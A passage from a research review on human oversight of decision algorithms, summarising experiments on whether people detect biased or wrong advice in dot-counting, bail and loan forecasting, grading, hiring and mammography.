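A common suggestion is that overseers should record their own view before they see the advice. This experiment required that in every round, so the advice on an image could not affect a participant's initial judgement of that image, but the advice on previous images still could. A caseworker who writes down her own assessment of each family before opening the score could have the same problem if last month's scores have changed her idea of what a high-risk family looks like.

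### Detecting a bias and correcting it

In 2022 Biermann and colleagues wrote that an overseer who notices something is wrong also needs to get the direction and size of the bias right, and to know how good her own judgement is compared with the algorithm's. They give the example of a physician who notices that an image-recognition system treats patients differently by race or gender but can't determine which group is worse off, or by how much.

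They think people in the explanation condition detected the problem but did not correct for it. People who saw that the algorithm sampled only from the edges kept further away from its advice, which suggests that they saw the problem, but their guesses got worse. The ideal response would have been to treat the advice as a minimum and guess higher, but the researchers found no sign that people did this. In 2022 they suspected that overconfidence led people to drop a bad estimate in favour of their own, which was worse. In 2025 they gave a simpler account, that participants had no better number available. The later account fits the finding that the explanation lowered trust in the algorithm but did not raise the share of people who stuck with their own first guess.

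The distinction between detecting and correcting the bias is useful, but the evidence that people detected it is weaker than it looks, because the distance to the advice doesn't show whether a guess was higher or lower. If the algorithm advises 600, a participant who notices the bias and guesses 1,500 moves away from the advice, and so does one who types in 50. On this measure the guess of 50 is the greater departure, at 2.5 against 0.9.

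Such guesses were not rare. Of the 20,208 second guesses in the four conditions, 1,294, or 6.4%, were below 100. Guesses of zero were much more common among people who had seen the explanation, and only those people produced a separate cluster of guesses between about 10 and 100. Biermann and colleagues go through several possible reasons:

- Some people may have typed zero to get through a task they disliked, not knowing that the next round would be the same. The zeros became fewer as the rounds went on, which fits.
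- People may have taken the explanation as an instruction to use the algorithm's method. But then their guesses should have landed near the advice.
- They may have counted the dots inside the three marked squares. The cluster lies below that number in every round.
- They may have given the average for one square. For advice of 600 that would be 24 dots, so the numbers fit. The researchers still think it unlikely, as someone would have to read the explanation carefully and misunderstand the task completely.

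They do not settle on any of these, but they repeated the analysis without the guesses below 100. People who had seen the explanation still did worse than people without information, but the difference was much smaller and only just significant (p = 0.047). The explanation still led people away from the advice, though now by less than feedback did. So some participants probably recognised the bias. However, a good part of the apparent harm came from people confused or annoyed by the explanation, and this is little evidence of whether an overseer who understands an algorithm can correct it.

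The effect was also slow to appear. In the first two rounds, people who had just read how the algorithm works still moved towards its advice on average. They began to move away consistently in round four, but in about half of the later rounds the shift was small enough to be due to chance.

### Why feedback helped

Participants who learned the true number after every round were off by a factor of 1.6 on average, compared with 2.5 for those without information. Biermann and colleagues point out that feedback also taught participants how good their own guesses were and roughly how many dots the last image contained, so the smaller error doesn't by itself show that they had learned not to trust the algorithm.

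The last of these may explain most of the improvement. People are poor at judging an absolute number of dots, but they can see quite well that one image has about twice as many as another. If they know that the previous image had 1,640 dots and the new one looks a little fuller, they can guess 1,900 without considering the algorithm. With feedback, second guesses were often remarkably close to the truth, and the researchers believe participants made them by comparing images in this way. In 2022 they went further and wrote that these participants did not seem to understand the algorithm's quality any better.

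The tables give that view some support. With feedback, people's first guesses were closer to the truth than the advice was in 14 of 16 rounds, so in most rounds they would have done better on average by ignoring it. Yet their average distance to the advice shrank slightly between first and second guess, from 0.82 to 0.71 over all rounds. The shift was significant in only five rounds, and a few extreme guesses may account for some of it. Still, people who had worked out that the algorithm was less accurate than they were had no reason to move towards its advice.

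A group with feedback and no advice would have shown how much of the improvement had to do with the algorithm, and the researchers suggest this as a further experiment. Until someone runs it, it is hard to say what the result implies for other kinds of oversight. Learning that the last child was safe does not give a caseworker a scale for judging the next one. She would need a long series of outcomes to get the other benefits of feedback, a sense of how accurate the algorithm is and how accurate she is.

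### Advice that alternates between good and bad

The 2025 paper adds 302 people who received both the explanation and feedback, but saw two kinds of image in alternate rounds. In odd rounds the dots were crowded towards the centre as before, and the advice was far too low. In even rounds the dots were spread evenly, so the same algorithm gave accurate advice.

Participants' second guesses were closer to the advice in the even rounds, when the advice was good. In the odd rounds, when it was bad, their guesses were about as far from it as the guesses of people who had seen only bad advice, so the good rounds had not made participants trust bad advice more. Biermann and colleagues conclude that people can adjust how much they rely on an algorithm if they understand why it fails. They contrast this with a well-known experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people tended to abandon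 an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes whose cause they could not know.

The measure is a problem here, too. Suppose a participant ignores the advice completely but, thanks to feedback, always guesses within 20% of the truth. In the even rounds, the advice is close to the truth, so her guess is close to the advice. In the odd rounds, the advice is perhaps a third of the true number, so her guess is far from it. She would appear to rely on the algorithm when it is good and drop it when it is bad. To rule this out, we would have to compare how far people moved from their first guess to their second in the two kinds of round, but the published comparison uses only second guesses.

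Even if the adjustment was real, it happened under favourable conditions. Participants could see the rule, could tell from the image whether it would work, and learned the right answer within a minute. The premise describes a situation without feedback or an explanation, and no participants saw alternating advice in that situation.

### From the 2022 paper to the 2025 version

Both papers use data from the same sessions in December 2021, but Biermann and colleagues changed what they emphasised. The first finding in the 2022 abstract is that "humans cannot verify the algorithm's quality" in this setting, and the paper's title comes from its argument about credence goods. The 2025 abstract mentions neither. Biermann and colleagues moved the analysis to an appendix and explain in the main text that they do not want to place much weight on it, because such results depend so much on the task.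 They also weakened the finding that explanation "hurts performance", now saying that it does not improve performance and possibly hurts it.

The 2022 version already cautioned that not all algorithms are credence goods, that its results apply where neither the person nor the algorithm is obviously better, and that people may behave differently when a task is less mathematical. The later version adds that participants had good reason to expect a capable algorithm, since they might assume that nobody would use it otherwise. It also responds to the objection that people generally cannot learn without feedback and an explanation, arguing that participants could learn because they did the task repeatedly and guessed both before and after seeing the advice. That was enough to notice a persistent gap between their guesses and the advice, but few participants had reason to trust their own sense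 of number enough to blame the algorithm for it.

The evidence better supports the more cautious reading. "Cannot" is too strong because the average includes people who did see the bias, and because moving towards the advice often improved the guess. The result still counts against the premise as a general assumption. People with no other information recorded their own paid guess in each of sixteen rounds. On average, they did not move away from advice that was always far too low, and their own guesses moved towards it.

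The closing recommendations changed as well. In 2022 the authors thought individual oversight was probably insufficient and preferred audits by organisations. In 2025 they hoped that people could be trusted to assess imperfect algorithms if they got enough information to learn from. The information that helped in their experiment was the right answer. They point out that the Commission's proposal for Article 14 never mentions feedback. The adopted list of what an overseer must be able to do doesn't mention it either.

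## Experiments on how people judge an adviser without learning the right answers

People in the dot-guessing experiment who got no feedback had only one adviser, and it was always wrong in the same direction. They might have done better if they could have compared good and bad advisers. Several research teams have tested this by giving people advisers whose accuracy the researchers knew and withholding the right answers. In most of these experiments, participants judged advisers at least partly by how often the advisers agreed with them.

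### Agreement, accuracy and confidence

Pescetelli and Yeung ran three laboratory experiments with 46 to 50 volunteers each. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, chose the one they thought held more dots, and marked how sure they were. They then heard a recorded voice give an adviser's opinion and could revise their answer. The difficulty adapted to each person so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no such feedback.

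The researchers measured trust by how participants rated the advisers and how far the advice moved their answers. The advisers had human faces and voices, so applying the results to algorithms requires assuming that people judge algorithms in a similar way.

In the first experiment, the advisers were right either 80% or 60% of the time, and their errors were independent of the participant's. After about a hundred encounters with each adviser, people without feedback were influenced more by the accurate ones. Their ratings also favored the accurate advisers, but the difference just missed statistical significance. The researchers found no reliable difference between people with and without feedback, although with 23 people in each group they could easily have missed a modest one. The result supports the premise, since people could rank advisers by comparison alone when the errors were independent.

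The second experiment removed that independence. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, because it usually disagreed when the participant was wrong. Another was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time. It agreed with about 79% of the participant's right answers and 83% of the wrong ones, so its agreement was, if anything, a slight sign that the participant was wrong.

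When people weren't told the right answers, they gave higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them, and the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect. Accuracy affected ratings most when people did get feedback, but they still rated advisers somewhat higher for agreeing with them.

However, the accurate advisers moved people's answers slightly more, even without feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung think participants were weighting agreement by their own confidence. If someone is 80% sure of an answer and the adviser disagrees, she should think there is a 20% chance that the adviser is right. If she is only guessing, the disagreement hardly counts against the adviser. People tend to feel surer when they are right, so a weighted tally favours an adviser who disagrees mostly when they are wrong. A computer model that kept such a tally predicted participants' final confidence slightly better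 than a model that only counted agreements.

The third experiment showed a weakness in the weighted tally. Three advisers were each correct 70% of the time and agreed with the participant equally often overall. When the participant's answer was correct, one adviser agreed more often if the participant was confident, another if the participant was unsure, and the third equally often either way.

People without feedback trusted the first adviser most, although its lead over the second was not statistically significant. People with feedback put the most trust in the second adviser, whose advice was the most informative. Pescetelli and Yeung call the first adviser "bias-sharing", but they only reproduced the pattern of agreement that a shared bias would create, without manipulating anyone's biases.

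They also simulated networks of agents who judge one another in this way. When the agents rarely learned the right answers, those with the same bias came to trust one another more than they trusted equally accurate agents with the opposite bias. More frequent feedback reduced this difference in trust.

### Models that share or correct people's mistakes

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested the cue with advice that participants believed came from a machine-learning model. For the first experiment, 301 American workers on Mechanical Turk predicted whether someone at a real speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. The workers read 22 facts about the pair, made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer, but never learned which predictions were correct.

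For the first 20 tasks, Lu and Yin chose cases on which people in a pilot study had felt confident and at least 80% of them had given the same answer. The majority was right on 14 of these. The researchers then wrote the predictions of three "models" by hand. Each model was also right on 14 tasks, but on a different set of 14.

| Agreement with the majority | Majority's errors the model shared | Majority's errors the model corrected | Model's errors where the majority was right |
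|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 40% | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The first model is useless to someone who thinks like the majority, because it only repeats her own answers. The last model is right every time she is wrong, but she sees only that its answers contradict hers on 12 tasks she felt sure about. She is right on half of those tasks and can't tell which half without the answers.

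Participants then did ten tasks on which people tend to be unsure, and all three models gave identical advice. People who had used the fully agreeing model followed this advice more than people who had used the 40% model, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread among individuals) was 0.34 for how often final answers matched the advice and 0.49 for how often people who had initially disagreed switched to the model's answer. By the usual rule of thumb, these are small to medium effects. People also rated the agreeing model as more accurate, competent and reliable, although it was no more accurate than the others.

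An overseer who judges algorithms this way will trust one that shares her mistakes and distrust one that corrects them. Suppose the caseworker too often takes an untidy home as a sign of danger. The predictions of a model with the same fault will match her judgement on those files, so she will come to trust it. The predictions of a model without the fault will differ from her judgement on cases where she feels sure, so she will trust it less. She would then scrutinise the second model more closely, although the first leaves her errors in place.

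### When people learn the model's overall accuracy

Lu and Yin's second experiment, with 466 new participants, was similar except that people learned the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 tasks. The accuracy was either 50% or 80%, and so was the model's agreement with the majority. Participants still did not find out which predictions were right.

Participants now relied more on the more accurate model (d = 0.39 and 0.32 on the two measures), and past agreement had no overall effect. Among those who saw the 80% figure, people whose model had agreed with them less often seemed to rely on it slightly more, but the difference was not significant.

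Lu and Yin suggest that these people had drawn a conclusion about their own ability. Someone who kept contradicting a model that turned out to be right 80% of the time may decide that she is bad at the task. That would be sound reasoning if errors were independent, because agreeing with the model half the time would then mean that she was only guessing, and agreeing 80% of the time would mean that she never made a mistake. But the majority was right on 70% of the tasks in both cases. Learning the model's accuracy corrected people's reliance on it, but may have given some of them a wrong idea of their own ability. The accuracy figure also has to come from somebody who knows the right answers.

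In a third experiment, Lu and Yin kept the level of agreement roughly constant and varied how sure people felt about the cases where they agreed with the model and the cases where they disagreed. Disagreement on cases people felt sure about reduced their reliance on the model (d of about 0.28) if they had also felt sure about the cases where they agreed, but made no significant difference if they had mostly agreed on cases where they were unsure. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel generally unsure about a task may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they are sure of.

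This evidence is weaker than that from the first two experiments. To equalise agreement across the groups, the researchers had to exclude about a quarter of the 402 participants based on their answers, which removes some of the protection that random assignment gives.

### Studies in which agreement mattered less

In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) expected to find the same effect in a more serious task but mostly did not. Their participants predicted whether defendants in Pennsylvania would be re-arrested within three years. The first 15 cases included ten hard ones, on which the algorithm agreed with the participant nine times, five times or once, depending on the participant's group. The researchers arranged this by switching between two real models of equal overall accuracy. Half the participants learned the outcome after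 each case.

In the 15 cases that followed, past agreement made almost no difference to how often people's answers matched the algorithm's. There were some signs that people who had seen five agreements relied on the algorithm more than those who had seen one, but only without feedback. Nine agreements did not raise reliance further. The researchers speculate that people found the algorithm redundant if it nearly always agreed with them and error-prone if it nearly always disagreed.

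Agreement did raise people's confidence in their own predictions when they received no feedback. Those who had seen five agreements rated their confidence 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had seen one. With feedback, there was no such effect. An algorithm that agrees with an overseer may therefore make her surer of her own judgement even though she has learned nothing about whether it is right.

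These results conflict with Lu and Yin's less than they seem to. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases where people were unsure, and people should learn little about an adviser from such cases if the confidence-weighted account is right. They also told everyone beforehand that the algorithm was well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, people who had this sort of information about an algorithm's quality relied on it instead of agreement. Finally, the 493 participants were split into 18 groups of about 27, so the study could easily have missed effects of the size Lu and Yin found.

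In Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, similarity did not make people more likely to follow an algorithm's advice either. Participants chose repeatedly among ten boxes with different average payoffs, a set-up known as a *bandit task* after the slot machine. They had 70 choices per round to find the best boxes, first alone and then with an algorithm's advice. The researchers had expected people to prefer an algorithm that shared their tendency to keep trying new boxes or to settle soon on one that paid well.

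Participants' choices matched the algorithm's advice about 57 times out of 70 when it quickly settled on an option, but only 35 times when it kept exploring. People who explored a lot themselves also followed an algorithm that explored less. Bao and colleagues suggest that participants may have taken consistency over time as a sign of expertise.

Similarity here meant a similar style of searching, and participants saw the payoff of every choice, so the study does not show what people do when they can judge an adviser only by whether it agrees with them. But if consistency does win trust, it is an unhelpful cue for finding systematic errors, because an algorithm that rates every poor family too high is also consistent.

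### What people expect of an algorithm beforehand

An overseer who disagrees with an algorithm has to rely partly on her existing beliefs about it and about herself to decide which of them is wrong.

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, used a quiz to measure how well people expect an AI to perform. In January 2023, 203 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 sets of 12 questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. A third of them never learned any scores. On average, these people expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they did, and another person to get 0.8 more. How well they thought they had done also affected their estimates for the AI less than their estimates for another person.

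The other participants saw the true scores after every set. They revised their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. The researchers had matched the AI systems to the human partners in accuracy, but after all 16 sets people still rated the AI higher, by about 0.6 points for accurate partners and 0.2 for inaccurate ones. They also expected the AI to perform more evenly across topics than a person would, even when the scores suggested otherwise. A caseworker with that expectation might assume that a model that does well on most families also does well on unusual ones.

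People's views of themselves changed even less. After 16 rounds of feedback, participants still predicted similar scores for themselves and for the inaccurate partners, who scored about three points lower than the average participant. If someone with a record of both scores does not see that she is the better judge, an overseer without such a record seems unlikely to conclude that the algorithm is wrong when they disagree.

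The AI systems in the quiz were language models from before 2023, so the exact gaps are weak evidence of what people expect now. The direction of the gaps is consistent with a newer study by Hanaki and colleagues, which found that people overpaid for an algorithm's stock forecasts.

The work of checking a system can instead lower people's opinion of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, had people review a simulated system that marks objects in images. Some only indicated whether the system was right, while others also corrected it by moving the boxes it had drawn. Those who made corrections thought the system less accurate and trusted it less. Whether they believed the system was learning from them made no significant difference.

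Honeycutt and colleagues say the effect held whether or not the system improved. In the image experiment, the system's true accuracy never changed, but all groups thought it was getting worse. Perhaps people who have to correct errors remember them better than the cases that needed no correction.

The effect did not appear when people corrected a system that sorts texts by topic, where they adjusted the list of words that best identified the topic. Which words are best is partly a matter of opinion, unlike whether an image contains an object. People thought the system was becoming more accurate over time, although its accuracy was again constant.

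## Experiments on bail, lending, public administration and grading

Guessing dots is very different from making the decisions that Article 14 covers. Other researchers have asked people to judge defendants, loan applicants, job candidates and pupils' work with advice from an algorithm. Some recruited professionals, while others used online workers who had probably never made such a decision.

### Forecasts about defendants and borrowers

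After an arrest, an American court must decide whether to hold the defendant in jail until trial. Many courts consult a risk score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss the court date or be arrested again if released. In June 2018, Green and Chen (*Disparate Interactions*, 2019) asked 554 Mechanical Turk workers to estimate this risk for 25 real defendants each, based on short profiles. One randomly chosen group also saw a risk score.

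*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, by Green and Chen, describes a larger experiment that followed in March 2019. In it, 1,156 workers judged defendants, and 732 estimated the risk that borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Each worker judged 40 cases. The courts had released all the defendants and the lender had granted all the loans, so the researchers knew how each case had turned out.

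The errors in the advice came from real models that Green and Chen built, which were about as accurate as those already in use. In pairs of defendants where only one broke the terms of release, the model gave that defendant the higher risk score about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For loans, the figure was 71%.

The researchers graded each forecast with a formula in which the outcome is 1 if the defendant or borrower failed and 0 otherwise:

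score = 1 − (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast of 30% therefore earns 0.91 if nothing goes wrong and 0.51 if something does.

| Who made the forecast | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw its forecast | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who forecast first and then saw it: first forecast | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| The same people: final forecast | 0.782 | 0.813 |
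| People who saw it and learned each outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Someone who answers 30% every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |

The algorithm usually made people more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the algorithm alone in every condition, so on average their departures from its advice made the forecasts worse. Groups that copied the algorithm more often scored higher, although this correlation fell just short of statistical significance for loans.

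The last row follows from the failure rates in the two samples, 32.3% for defendants and 26% for borrowers. Someone who relied only on a rough idea of the failure rate would have slightly outscored the average worker who saw both the profile and the algorithm's forecast. The profiles evidently held little information about who would fail, so an overseer has little basis for deciding that a particular forecast is wrong.

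At the end, participants rated the algorithm's accuracy and their confidence in their own decisions on five-point scales. Neither rating rose with actual performance in any condition. Participants who forecast first rated the algorithm lower when it had done better on their cases. Green and Chen conclude that people could not evaluate the algorithm or themselves.

This test of whether people could judge the algorithm's accuracy was nearly impossible to pass. Everyone saw the same model, so its performance varied between participants only because they drew different cases. With 40 cases each, chance would typically move the model's average score by only about 0.03. Most participants also never learned any outcomes. The group that did is a fairer test, and its ratings didn't track the algorithm's performance either, but a difference of 0.03 is hard to notice even when the outcomes are known.

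Green and Chen also checked whether participants relied more on the algorithm when its forecast scored well. Participants did so in only one of ten comparisons, and relied on it less in three. But a forecast of 30% scores badly for any defendant who later misses court, even if exactly 30 in 100 similar defendants do. To discount the algorithm in those cases, participants would have needed information it lacked. They saw the five facts it used, plus the defendant's race and gender. A caseworker who has visited the home may know much more, and we can learn little from these experiments about how well she would use that knowledge.

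Learning the outcomes made people less accurate, unlike in the dot-guessing experiment. Among those judging defendants, 43% copied the algorithm's forecast in the first case, but only about 26% did so after seeing an outcome. Many switched to 0% or 100%. Feedback in the dot experiment gave the exact number, whereas a court learns only whether a defendant came back. Someone who expects forecasts to come true will therefore think a forecast of 30% was wrong whether or not the defendant returns.

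The model did not use race, but participants responded to it differently depending on the defendant's race. When it forecast a higher risk than people had estimated without it, participants who saw the forecast moved 50% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 12% of the way for white ones. This gap of 38 percentage points shrank to 7 when participants had to make their own forecast first. In the 2018 experiment, people were also more inclined to raise the risk above the algorithm's figure for Black defendants. Letting people override an algorithm can therefore add a bias that its advice did not have.

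All of this comes from lay people with little at stake. A worker could earn at most five cents per forecast, and copying the algorithm throughout would have earned the average participant about six cents more over 40 cases. A judge has stronger reasons to take care, but may also fear the blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime. (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published in 2024, describes a randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings.)

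A judge also has to weigh risk against other goals, which a forecasting task leaves out. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) argue that more accurate predictions may not lead to better decisions if the scores make people focus more on risk and less on other values. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk on their joint work, reports that participants who saw risk scores did become more averse to risk.

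### The effect of being allowed to adjust

If people's changes to advice tend to make it worse, an organisation might get better decisions by forbidding changes. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) compared forbidding changes with allowing them. The 292 online participants chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and an equally accurate one from another participant. Some had to accept the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

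In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time. The option to adjust its recommendations raised that share by 7 percentage points but made the final decisions less accurate. People were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was among the least accurate, so they chose which recommendations to change worse than if they had picked at random. One possible reason is that people and the algorithm found the same cases hard.

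Giving staff the option to adjust may still be worthwhile where they would otherwise refuse to use a good algorithm. This experiment could not show such a benefit because the human adviser was as accurate as the algorithm, so more people choosing the algorithm brought no gain.

### Teachers and a wrong grade

Professionals might do better than online workers, particularly when the error is easy to see. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a pupil's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect. The teachers had to enter the grade they thought the exercise deserved.

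The grade of 5 was too harsh in half the scenarios, where four correct answers merited an 8, and too lenient in the other half, where one correct answer merited a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to either "a colleague" or an AI system. Nothing else differed between the two versions, so any difference in the teachers' responses had to come from their beliefs about the source.

When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.38 points from the fair grade on average, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought an AI had given it. This unadjusted difference of 0.20 points is about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is the source of their headline figure of 22%.

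When the grade was too lenient, the average distances were 1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI, and the difference was not significant. So the teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague only when the grade was too strict.

The label mattered less than the grade itself. The original error was three points, and whoever had supposedly made it, the teachers left about half of it in place when the grade was too harsh and more than half when it was too lenient. A lack of information can't explain this, because they had the marked answers in front of them. Some may have disagreed that each answer was worth exactly two points, or been reluctant to give any pupil a 2. Several wrote that grading should take account of illness, learning difficulties or a child's home life, but such reasons would hardly lead a teacher to keep a grade that was too low.

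Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the AI label's effect to a belief that a strict AI is competent. The evidence for this is weaker, because they asked about the grader's ability only after the teachers had entered a grade, and teachers may have adjusted their opinion to fit that grade. The researchers also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

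The effect of the label was clearest among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree and those who felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they do not support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology make better overseers.

Because every grade was wrong, the experiment cannot measure false alarms, and a teacher who changed every grade would look like an excellent overseer. It also cannot show what happens when errors are rare. Teachers may check a grade less carefully after approving 99 correct ones, while teachers in a study may suspect a trick and check more carefully than usual. The teachers in this study had no financial reason to check carefully, since the researchers gave 50 cents to charity for each completed survey whatever the answers.

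In October 2025 the same team registered another experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, to test whether explanations and information about context help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

### Discriminatory advice

The teachers could work out the fair grade from one exercise, but an overseer can rarely recognise discrimination from a single case. Advice discriminates against a woman if a man with the same qualifications would have received different advice, and the overseer sees only the woman's case.

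Suppose an algorithm recommends one of two equally qualified applicants, a man and a woman. A fair algorithm would pick the man half the time, and a biased one might pick him 65% of the time. In any single case, the biased algorithm is only 1.3 times as likely as the fair one to recommend the man. An overseer would need to see about 45 such pairs for the difference to reach two standard errors. Real applicants also differ in other ways, so there is nearly always a reason that could justify the choice.

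An overseer who shares an algorithm's bias may miss it even after many cases. An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, shows how this can happen. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair.

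The applicants were real people who had earlier solved timed sums and played a game in which they could repay money lent to them. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had solved, or how much the applicant had repaid. One group of professionals decided alone. A second received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality. The third received them from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. In the researchers' tests, the fair models predicted the applicants' results correctly about 85% of the time and the generic ones about 91%.

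Germans and Italians each preferred people of their own nationality. A German banker who compared the generic AI's recommendations with his own judgement would therefore have agreed with it about Germans, while an Italian banker might have noticed a difference.

The researchers told the professionals that the generic AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed them the AI's preferences. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a bias they already know about, which should be easier than finding one.

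The professionals followed the fair AI no more than the generic one, and they followed neither very much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a form of under-reliance.

Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no gender preference, while those who used the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. A low rate of agreement with an algorithm therefore does not prove that overseers have filtered out its bias.

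The experiment paid participants for picking applicants who performed well, not for being fair, and the discriminatory AI was the more accurate of the two, so they had no financial reason to resist it. Employers may create a similar conflict, but in a real company a discrimination claim or a colleague's disapproval could give people a reason to resist.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences, and overrode the fair AI to follow their own preferences. But their figures show that professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as strongly with either AI as with none, so the AI did not strengthen the biases people brought to the task.

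*Selective adherence* means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They found no automation bias, meaning that participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. They did find selective adherence among members of the public, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

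Civil servants did not show this effect. They took part shortly after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' discriminatory use of an algorithm to investigate childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect the scandal had made them more alert. If so, professionals can learn to resist advice that fits a stereotype, but these civil servants learned to do so from public exposure of a systematic error, not from comparing judgements case by case.

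A more recent experiment, designed with newer systems in mind, suggests that the problem persists. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen applicants for 16 occupations with simulated AI models that preferred certain races. People's choices mirrored the AI's bias, according to *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an article in the trade publication HRD. Bias fell by 13% if participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious bias. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, said the team used a laboratory experiment because real hiring data are almost impossible to obtain.

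An overseer who recognises discrimination may still let it pass. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals from their study afterwards and found that the interviewees put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never found out whether the decisions had been right.

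## Experiments with doctors

The bankers and recruiters whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. Doctors are better placed because they train for years on the kind of case they later oversee, and a biopsy or a panel of specialists can often establish what was wrong with the patient. If any overseers can tell when an algorithm is wrong, doctors should be able to.

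### Wrong suggestions among right ones

Researchers can test directly whether doctors notice an algorithm's errors by mixing deliberately wrong advice with correct advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

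| Radiologists | Correct after right advice | Correct after wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 17.7% |

The last column follows from the first, because a radiologist who misreads a case after correct advice must have departed from that advice. The study did not measure how well the radiologists read mammograms without advice. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder, that would explain some of the drop, but it is very unlikely to explain all 60 percentage points.

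Jabbour and colleagues did measure how accurate clinicians were without AI. Between April 2022 and January 2023 they gave descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each was meant to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a biased one.

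Without a model's help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this to 75.9%, and the biased model lowered it to 61.7%. Some clinicians also saw an explanation that highlighted the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy was 77.4% with the ordinary model and 63.9% with the biased one, though the small gain with the biased model could be due to chance.

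Some of these explanations should have revealed the error. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that researchers presented as a predictor of pneumonia but that predicted the patient's age. The model highlighted bones instead of lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

The model's bias was systematic, but three predictions were far too few for the clinicians to see the pattern. They could catch an error only by trusting their own reading of that case over the model's prediction.

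Wrong advice may mislead doctors whether or not they think it came from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it carried.

### Experience and the hit rate

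An experienced doctor might follow less wrong advice simply because she follows less advice of any kind. She would then also reject more right advice. The mammography readers did not show this pattern. The very experienced ones gave the correct rating after wrong advice more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, and they rejected right advice slightly less often. In the terms of signal detection theory, experience seems to have raised their sensitivity and not just moved their threshold. (Someone who rejected a wrong category but chose another wrong one counts as a failure here, so the true hit rates may be higher.)

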